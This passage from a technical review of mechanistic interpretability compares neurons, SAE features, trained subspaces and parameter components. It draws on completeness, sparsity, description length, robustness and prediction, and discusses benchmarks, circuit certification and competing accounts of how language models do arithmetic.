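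An adapter trained on only 10 examples had a better tradeoff than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens but a worse one across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The adapters weren't independent of VPD, though, because their training examples came from places where the VPD subcomponent was important.

A hand edit can do worse than an adapter even if the prediction behind it was right, because training adjusts the adapter until it has the desired effect, whether or not anyone understands the model. Bushnaq and colleagues based their hand edit on a reading of two directions, and it was the first technique they tried. They say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons, so we can't use this one success to estimate how often such edits would work.

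The edit also tests only half of the subcomponent, because it replaces the write direction. Its success therefore mostly shows that $V_c$ detects emoticons well. A researcher could train a classifier to detect emoticons from the same hidden activations and attach the "o" direction to that instead. To show that VPD's units predict better than other units, we would need to compare the two edits, preferably on many behaviours that someone else chose.

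### Patches on new prompts

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public competition that compares several kinds of units. In one part, researchers propose where a model stores a variable, and the test is whether patching that variable has the effect an algorithm predicts. Each task has training prompts, validation prompts and a public test set, and researchers have to upload their units to get a score on a private test set. The benchmark also fixes which prompts to patch from, so researchers can't choose convenient ones.

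A multiple-choice task shows how specific the predictions are. Suppose one prompt has options labelled A to D and the last is correct, while another has options labelled W to Z and the second is correct. If we patch the position of the correct option from the second prompt into the first, the model should output B, the first prompt's second label. If we patch the answer label instead, it should output X. Patching a unit that mixes the two variables can't produce both results.

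The next table gives the percentage of patches that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets.

| Units patched | Position of the correct option | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found with DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
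| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS, which learns a rotation from patches, did best on all three variables. This was expected, since only its training adjusted the directions themselves to make the patches work. For the coordinates, SAE features and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), training only chose which existing units to patch. DAS's lead over the other methods therefore reflects extra supervision as well as a better basis.

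The comparison between coordinates and SAE features is fairer because both were selected by the same method. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but they use that word for any coordinate of a hidden vector. These experiments patched the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so we have little reason to expect its coordinates to mean anything. Failing to beat them is a worse result for SAEs than the word "neurons" suggests, and we can't conclude anything about MLP neurons from it.

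Patching the whole vector is a useful baseline because it carries over every variable at once, so it should fail when one variable is predicted to change while another stays the same. For the answer to the multiple-choice question, however, patching the whole vector reached 100% in the best layer, the same as DAS, so a perfect score there is not evidence for any particular basis.

The carry was the hardest variable to find. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, every method performed at about chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. Results may have been slightly better for Llama because it treats a multi-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma splits it up. Sutter and colleagues later found a parasite feature for the carry.

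Results can depend a lot on the training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team entered two extensions of DAS. Both added a non-linear step to the training, and one also added a small neural network. For the country of a city in Llama, the average rose from 58% with DAS to 70% with either extension. For the carry, the simpler extension scored 53%, about the same as DAS, and the team submitted no result for the other. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like these may find variables the model itself doesn't use, and call for more controls. The private test set can't show whether this has happened, because a map that creates the variable, rather than finding it in the model, may also work on new prompts.

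These tests use new prompts but not new kinds of intervention. DAS learns from patches of one variable and is then tested on more patches of the same variable. A harder version of the benchmark would train on patches of one variable and test on ablations, or on patches of two variables at once.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a unit is part of how a model solves a task, checking that unit should help us predict when the model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, changing each task's inputs in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. One task asks whether an item's price falls within a given range. Switching the currency from dollars to lira lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typos lowered it to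 80%.

Counterfactual simulation starts with an algorithm for the task and uses DAS to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables. It then takes a variable's value from a new input and patches it into several familiar inputs that the model gets right. If the outputs change as they would under the algorithm, the model has probably computed the variable correctly, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new input.

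Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, known as AUC-ROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt:

| Test inputs | Model's confidence | Classifier at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
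|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar inputs | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar inputs | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The "names" task is indirect object identification. For confidence and simulation, each number is for the best version of the method.

The classifier was the best method for prices on familiar inputs, but it did little better than guessing once the currency changed. It had evidently learned to use something that correlated with mistakes only on familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. It scored lower than confidence, 0.86 against 0.93, when the prompts for an instruction-following task became longer.

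Part of this advantage may come from the method rather than the units. The same results include a cleaner comparison, between classifiers of the same kind trained on different parts of the activations. One trained on the subspace that DAS had found beat one trained on everything orthogonal to it in seven of the ten changes. The subspace is much smaller than what surrounds it, so this is good evidence that units with a causal role generalise better. Seven out of ten is still far from consistent, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare neurons or SAE features as alternatives.

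Huang and colleagues also found that units with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some units in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes on unfamiliar inputs poorly. The researchers think the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not it gets the answer right. When patching alone can't separate two candidate units because their IIA is similar, they suggest preferring the one that better predicts mistakes.

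### How many interventions does a claim need?

Some claims about a mechanism can't be settled by any number of experiments of a given kind. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens and what it takes to settle the others. They consider claims that a quantity exceeds a threshold, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts". A certificate is a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence to assert such a claim. Its probability of asserting a false claim must be at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is.

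The difficulty depends on the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. He and colleagues define the information distance to it as

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\text{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ is any mechanism for which the claim is false, and $P_\theta^a$ is the distribution of results when we run intervention $a$ on $\theta$. The weight $w_a$ is the share of trials we use for $a$. The formula finds the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth when we divide our trials in the best way.

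If $D^*$ is 0, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues also describe an adaptive experiment whose cost approaches this bound as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

Suppose patching one set of heads works on 95% of prompts, and we claim that it works on more than 90%. The closest success rate that would make the claim false is exactly 90%, which gives a $D^*$ of about 0.0167. With $\alpha$ at 5%, we need at least 179 patches. If the true rate is 91%, $D^*$ falls to about 0.00057 and we need at least 5,200. That is about 29 times as many patches for a gap one-fifth the size, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In experiments on small models, the number of patches actually needed was between 3.5 and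 19 times the lower bound.

A distance of 0 means that the permitted experiments give the same results under both mechanisms. For example, He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with identical outputs at a particular delay, so no test of the outputs at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but respond differently to a magnet.

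By the same formula, we should test rival bases on the interventions where their predictions differ most, instead of repeating one on which they agree.

He and colleagues tested circuit claims in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. First they searched for small sets of attention heads that carried the answer, and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot study. Before the main test, they registered each claim, the sets of heads that might support it, and a range for the number of interventions it would need. They then patched the heads on newly drawn pairs of prompts.

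They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set also passed a check on a separate sample. This success rate is weaker evidence than their predictions of how many interventions each claim would need, because they registered only claims that the pilot study had supported, and ran only those predicted to need a manageable number. The actual number fell inside the registered range for 89% of the certified claims, against a target of 80%. So the ranges were slightly too wide, but a small pilot was enough to plan the experiment.

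Registration and a proper stopping rule also guard against choosing units by luck. In six models the size of GPT-2 small, He and colleagues examined what happens when a researcher tests every candidate set on the same prompts and accepts the claim if any set passes. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

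Showing that a circuit is the smallest possible is much harder than showing that it works. A single working set of three heads proves that three are enough, but proving that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. In six of 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues found the exact size. Alibaba's Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to recall capital cities, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. A prediction about one model's circuit may therefore fail on a closely related model.

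These audits used attention heads as the units and didn't compare them with other kinds of units. The method needs only a record of which interventions succeeded, so researchers could apply it to neurons, SAE features or subspaces. They would still have to choose the kind of intervention, and a certificate for patching doesn't cover ablation or steering.

### Control without normal use

Predictions about a unit can be perfect even if the unit plays no part in how the model normally works. Suppose a neuron is 0 on all ordinary text, like the dormant coordinate in the patching illusion, but its output weights strongly favour the word "Paris". A researcher could predict that setting it to 5 will make the model output "Paris", and be right on every prompt.

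Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that a successful intervention doesn't show that the effect will hold on new kinds of input.

Predictions can also cover normal use if researchers choose interventions that resemble it. They can keep each unit within the range of values it takes on ordinary text and predict how its natural variation affects the output. They can also predict how much performance the model will lose when they remove the unit. By this standard, Arora and colleagues' single neuron is better evidence than their clusters, because they never reversed the neuron's sign but allowed factors as low as −4 for the clusters. The emoticon edit is weaker evidence about normal use because it made the subcomponent write something it had not written before.

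Removing part of a model can also mislead, because other parts may compensate. A researcher who expects this should name those parts beforehand and predict the effect of removing them as well.

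## Do the criteria agree?

The five criteria often favour different bases. Some of this follows from their definitions, and researchers have found more disagreement by scoring the same units in several ways.

### How the criteria are related

Most of the criteria are easy to pass. Any full set of coordinates reconstructs activations perfectly, any basis agreed on beforehand is perfectly reproducible, and a lookup table is as sparse as possible. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything without giving any useful insight into the model.

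Several criteria can agree on a worthless basis if they all miss the same fault, so passing more of them isn't always more convincing. A lookup table built from a fixed list of texts reconstructs the activations on those texts perfectly, has an L0 of 1, and comes out the same whoever builds it. It fails only when we count the bits needed to send the dictionary or try the table on a new text.

Sparsity and description length overlap because L0 is one factor in the formula for an SAE's code length, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$. If the precision $B$ and the dictionary size $D$ are fixed, a sparser SAE always has a shorter code. If either varies, the two criteria can disagree. The GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65 needed about 1,405 bits per activation vector. One with a million features and an L0 of 60 would be sparser but need about 1,600 bits.

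Predictive success overlaps with completeness and robustness. If researchers claim that a circuit is faithful, they are predicting that the behaviour will survive when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and if they claim that a unit keeps its role on new inputs, that is also a prediction. A basis that predicted the result of every intervention on every input would meet both criteria, but researchers can only try a few. The supposed carry subspace in Llama, for example, passed patching tests but failed an ablation.

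Other criteria conflict, such as sparsity and prediction. Suppose an SAE has one unit for "mammal" and one for "pig", so a text about a pig activates both. Training can lower L0 by making the first unit respond to every mammal except pigs and adding the mammal direction to the pig unit. The reconstruction is just as good, and a text about a pig now activates one unit instead of two. Karvonen and colleagues measure this effect, called feature absorption. It makes the dictionary sparser but harder to use for prediction, because someone who took the first unit to mean "mammal" would wrongly expect ablating it to remove that information from texts about pigs.

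### Can the units be told apart?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared neurons with SAE features on two scores they call fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of activation variance that the units reconstruct, so it involves no ablation. Stability measures whether one combination of units could be mistaken for another.

Let $K$ be the largest number of units active at once. Let $\mu$, the coherence, be the largest overlap between the directions of any two units, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. If

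$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

then no activation vector can be built from $K$ or fewer units in two different ways. To see why, suppose that two such combinations gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most $2K$ units that add up to zero. The other $2K-1$ units would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each could cancel at most a share $\mu$ of it. That is possible only if $(2K-1)\mu$ is at least 1.

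The three clock directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees break this condition. They add up to zero, so the sum of the first two is the negative of the third. If feature strengths can be negative, we can't tell which combination produced that vector. The overlap between these directions is 0.5, which is above the limit of 1/3 for $K = 2$.

The limit quickly becomes very strict as $K$ grows. For $K = 50$ it is 1/99, or about 0.01. Hu and colleagues therefore allow exceptions. They drop the pairs of units that overlap most and the inputs with the most active units, keep a share $q$ of each, and check whether what remains meets the condition. The stability score is the largest $q$ that passes. They measure overlap with an inner product adapted to the dictionary instead of ordinary cosine similarity.

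Neurons had high fidelity and low stability in tests of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with prompts about roughly 20,000 entities. Published SAEs generally had higher stability but lower fidelity.

The low score is weak evidence about whether neurons are meaningful, because $K$ counts every neuron that isn't exactly zero, which in a gated MLP is nearly all of them. With 10,000 active neurons, the limit on coherence would be about 0.00005, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, some pair among 10,000 directions must overlap by at least 0.018. MLP neurons therefore fail the test because they are numerous and nearly all active. Any set of perpendicular coordinates has a coherence of 0 and passes even if every coordinate is active, so a random rotation of the residual stream would pass.

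The result also depends on which activations Hu and colleagues call neurons. In their theory, neurons are the coordinate axes of the representation, which are perpendicular and would pass. In their experiments, neurons are the values that enter the MLP's output matrix, and each neuron's direction is its column in that matrix. Arora and colleagues used these same hidden activations to find small circuits. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues counted only the neurons that one behaviour needs, whereas $K$ also includes neurons with no noticeable effect on it.

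Hu and colleagues then trained a new type of SAE, BiJumpReLU, which keeps a unit's value only if it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. They compared it with other SAEs trained on the same data, and it had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text:

| Type of SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
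|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, 50 active units | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

So fidelity and stability don't have to conflict. But the stability score depends heavily on how many units are active. For a TopK SAE with 50 active units, the score is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 0.01. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 37%, close to the 39.3% in the table. If only 20 units could be active, random directions would score about 78%. A high score may therefore mainly reflect the SAE's sparsity.

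Stability in this sense also doesn't mean that another training run would find the same units. Rotating a whole dictionary changes every direction but keeps the overlaps between them the same, so two dictionaries with no directions in common can have equal coherence. SAEs also rank differently on the two kinds of stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than JumpReLU SAEs, but JumpReLU SAEs scored higher in most of Hu and colleagues' comparisons.

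### Does better reconstruction make an SAE more useful?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAEs with lower reconstruction error at a given L0 are also better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model and scored them on eight measures. One tests whether a single unit is enough to detect a known concept. Another tests whether changing some units can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives the local language as French.

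How accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given L0 didn't reliably predict its other scores. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. It reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures when L0 was between 40 and 200.

Enlarging the dictionary also had mixed effects. SAEs with 65,000 units reconstructed activations better than those with 4,000, and their units were easier to describe, but most types of SAE became worse at separating concepts. Lowering L0 often made units easier to understand but worsened reconstruction and increased absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. That range is below the value of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of mixed features in the same model. Karvonen and colleagues also advise against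 combining the measures into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two should not be used. Both ablate the units most closely associated with a concept and check the effect on classifiers. In some settings, their scores fell as an SAE was trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. These two tests account for two of the Matryoshka SAE's five wins, so its advantage is less certain.

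Chanin also compared how different measures ranked the same SAEs. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for four SAEs with large differences in design and 0.08 for four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, several measures ranked a different one first for each of three training seeds. Two noisy measures of the same quality would also rank SAEs differently, so the low correlations don't prove that the measured qualities conflict. The benchmark is good evidence that low reconstruction error isn't enough, but small differences in its scores can't show which criteria conflict.

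### Which units are easier to understand?

People may also prefer a basis because its units are easier to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand units, using 481 participants and two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images and two new ones. Participants chose the new image that belonged with the activating set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

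Colin and colleagues matched a dictionary direction to each of 80 neurons per network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and picked the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method approximates activations by adding non-negative amounts of a few learned patterns.

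| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment dealt with a flaw in the first. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can pick the image without a monkey and never notice what activates the unit. Choosing contrasting images from similar categories made this harder, and the dictionary's lead grew. Colin and colleagues say the control only partly worked.

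The lead is statistically significant in all three experiments, but the method favours the dictionary. If a neuron responds to several patterns, the matching direction is meant to capture only one, so the direction's images should look more alike than the neuron's. The results show that people can understand a neuron's responses better when those responses are separated into patterns, but not that a dictionary learned from all of a layer's activations would have the same advantage, or that the result holds for language models.

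The choice of basis also affected which network seemed easier to understand. ResNet50 did better than VGG16 when participants saw dictionary directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly when participants saw neurons.

Ease of understanding is a separate standard from causal truth. In the letter-pair example, the coordinate that detects matching letters is easy to understand, but the network doesn't use it. A network could also depend on a quantity that people have no word for. Colin and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate separately how much each unit affected the network's output. In ResNet50, the dictionary directions were easier to understand than the neurons but not significantly more important. In VGG16, they were slightly more important.

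Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw the same distinction using neuroscience and earlier work on image networks. How selectively a unit responds can be a poor guide to how much a task depends on it, although changing some interpretable units does affect behaviour. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs that are easier to interpret are also better for steering language models. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score was how well a language model could use descriptions of the features to predict when they would activate. The steering score was how well adding a feature's direction moved the model's text towards a concept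 without making it less fluent or less responsive to instructions. The rank correlation between the scores was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one that was easier to interpret also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at features with large effects on the model's predictions.

Chanin also cites a study in which dictionaries of random features scored as well as trained SAEs on automatic descriptions, concept detection and causal editing, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that the SAE learned anything in training.

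### What researchers have measured

The next table compares four kinds of unit on the five criteria. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far gives a comparable measurement. "Trained subspaces" are subspaces researchers find by training on patches, as in DAS. All the results for parameter components come from VPD on a language model with 67 million parameters.

| Criterion | Neurons | SAE features | Trained subspaces | Parameter components |
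|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: nearly perfect for verb agreement | Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: similar to neurons, with the error term allowed in the circuit | Sutter and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: ablating a supposed carry subspace barely affected addition | Bushnaq and colleagues: loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, and long adversarial searches break the model |
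| Sparsity | Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: about 200 neurons for verb agreement | Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: circuits of similar size | — | Bushnaq and colleagues: about 205 of 9,972 active at each token position |
| Description length | — | Ayonrinde and colleagues, GPT-2: about 1,405 bits per vector, without the dictionary | — | Bushnaq and colleagues: used to group subcomponents |
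| Robustness | *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia 1B: 18 neurons and one attention head still work on Wikipedia sentences | Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2: 52% of features return in at least 95% of other runs | Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B: better than the remaining activations at predicting errors in seven of ten new settings | Bushnaq and colleagues: less feature splitting than transcoders |
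| Prediction | Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: steering one neuron often changes the answer from capital to state | Mueller and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: 38% to 64% of patches have the predicted effect | Mueller and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B: 54% to 77% of patches have the predicted effect | Bushnaq and colleagues: one hand edit worked, with side effects |

We can't use the table to rank the four kinds of unit, because few of its entries come from the same test. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on circuit size, and Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with trained subspaces on patching. But Mueller and colleagues didn't test MLP neurons, so we can't combine the two results to compare neurons with trained subspaces. The results for parameter components come from a model less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

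Entries in the same row can measure different things. Under robustness, for example, the neuron result concerns new sentences, while the SAE result concerns new training runs. A direct test of whether the criteria agree would score all four kinds of unit on the same behaviour in the same model, and repeat this with new seeds to separate real conflicts from noise.

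## Are the arithmetic heuristics found in neurons a fact about the model?

Researchers who studied arithmetic in single neurons found thousands of special-case rules, while those who studied directions or groups of neurons found something closer to a procedure. Several of them used the same models, so the difference may come from the units they chose to analyze.

### Thousands of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", used numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators, and each answer fit in one token. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B unless stated otherwise.

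They first patched whole attention heads and MLPs and found a circuit of a few heads and all the MLPs, with an average faithfulness of 0.96 under mean ablation. A linear classifier could read the answer accurately only at the last token position, and only from layer 16 onwards. So they patched the neurons of the later MLPs one at a time and kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons. Faithfulness remained high when they set the other neurons in those layers to their mean activations.

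Many of the chosen neurons had recognisable patterns. One was strongly active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its output raised the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues defined five kinds of heuristic by hand:

- a number or answer falls in a range
- it leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5
- it has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place
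- the two numbers are equal
- the answer to a division is one of a few values

To test whether a neuron follows a heuristic that covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many the heuristic covers. For heuristics about the answer, they instead ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly its output favours the correct answer. They labelled the neuron with the heuristic if the overlap was at least 60%, and a neuron could have several labels. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The other 9%, about 290 neurons, had no pattern they could clearly identify.

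The 60% threshold is harder to meet for some rules than for others. "The first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that ignored parity would overlap with it by about 50%. For "the first number ends in 0", chance overlap is only about 10%. Nikankin and colleagues had no known correct labels to check against and chose the threshold by inspecting errors by hand. So 91% of neurons fit some rule on a long list fairly well, but this doesn't mean the rules explain 91% of the computation.

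Their ablations are better evidence. Setting all the neurons with one label to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts where that rule applies, and by less on other prompts. In another experiment, they used each prompt's numbers and correct answer to work out which rules apply, then ablated the neurons that best fitted those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. The labels therefore help predict when a neuron matters, but they would also do so if each rule were only a rough description of something else the neuron responds to.

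Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each slightly boost the right answer, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

### Circles instead of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activation vectors for different numbers had strong periodic components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that grows roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of nine functions: $a$ itself, and

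$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. Increasing the number by $T$ moves it once around the circle, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point when $T = 10$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the circles and the line together a helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted vector for the right one. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the true activation raised it by 8.34, the activation's first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. The helix is not just a flexible curve that would fit anything, because the fit also worked on numbers they had left out and had no causal effect when they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled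 order.

They propose that the models add numbers by adding angles on these circles, a procedure called the Clock that other researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. On the period-10 circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

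The evidence is good for the beginning and end of this procedure, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two angles. The helix for $a+b$ also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other models. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs are gated.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a later paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, did find circles in Llama 3.1 8B. It describes an addition module in layer 18 whose neurons separate into groups by the period they read and write. The model also uses this module for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. When the researchers moved the module's output along all the circles at once, the model's choice of month changed accordingly. But they had to make the circles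 many times larger than normal, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily uses them.

### Digits and transcoder features

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by digit position. They used three-digit sums and differences with no carrying, and scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguishes the sub-problems in one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. Then they patched the activations of high-scoring neurons from one prompt into another. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685. Patching the units neurons from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 575.

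| Digit patched, addition | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

The table gives the share of patches that changed the answer to exactly the intended number. The results are impressive because a patch that only damaged the model would rarely produce 575. But they come from whichever of seven score thresholds worked best, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these circuits, which is a coarser division than 200 neurons per layer.

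The digit circuits also leave out carrying. Patching the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 582 if those neurons pass on the carried 1, and 572 if they don't. Answers without the carry gained far more probability, so some other part of the model must handle it.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. Among the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit and layer, they found one in the units circuit that responds to even answers and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to answers from 900 to 999. But whether a number is even depends only on its last digit, so a neuron that detects even answers will tend to score highly for the units circuit. The match between rule and circuit is therefore largely a result of how they selected the neurons. It shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that the digit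 circuit is more basic.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, is described with the features of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons, its computation of 36 + 59 splits into two paths. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. The 6-plus-9 feature is also active on text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose founding year makes 1995 the right date. Replacing it there with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

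Many of these features look like the heuristics in neurons, so narrow rules aren't unique to the neuron basis. Some, such as features for sums that begin with certain digits, don't reduce to a few periodic functions. But a transcoder, like the SAEs in the clock-hand example, has to cover a circle with several separate directions, so it may produce narrow rules even if the model uses a smooth circle.

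### How one mechanism could produce both pictures

The following example is an illustration, not evidence about any model. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle and is active only when the cosine exceeds 0.7:

$$\text{activation}(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right) - 0.7\right)$$

| Last digit of $x$ | Cosine | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
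| 2 or 8 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0 |

A plot of this neuron would show that it responds to numbers ending in 9, 0 or 1, but the classification test of Nikankin and colleagues would label it "ends in 0" with a perfect score. The score would be perfect because that rule covers a tenth of all numbers, and the neuron is most active on exactly that tenth.

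Nine more neurons, each with the cosine shifted by one more digit, would give a rule for every other last digit. Yet all ten would read the same two quantities, because

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x-d)}{10}\right) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right) + \sin\left(\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)\sin\left(\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right)$$

On the period-100 circle, a neuron centred on 50 with the same threshold would be active from 38 to 62, which would look like a range heuristic. Two circles could therefore produce ten or twenty rules that appear unrelated.

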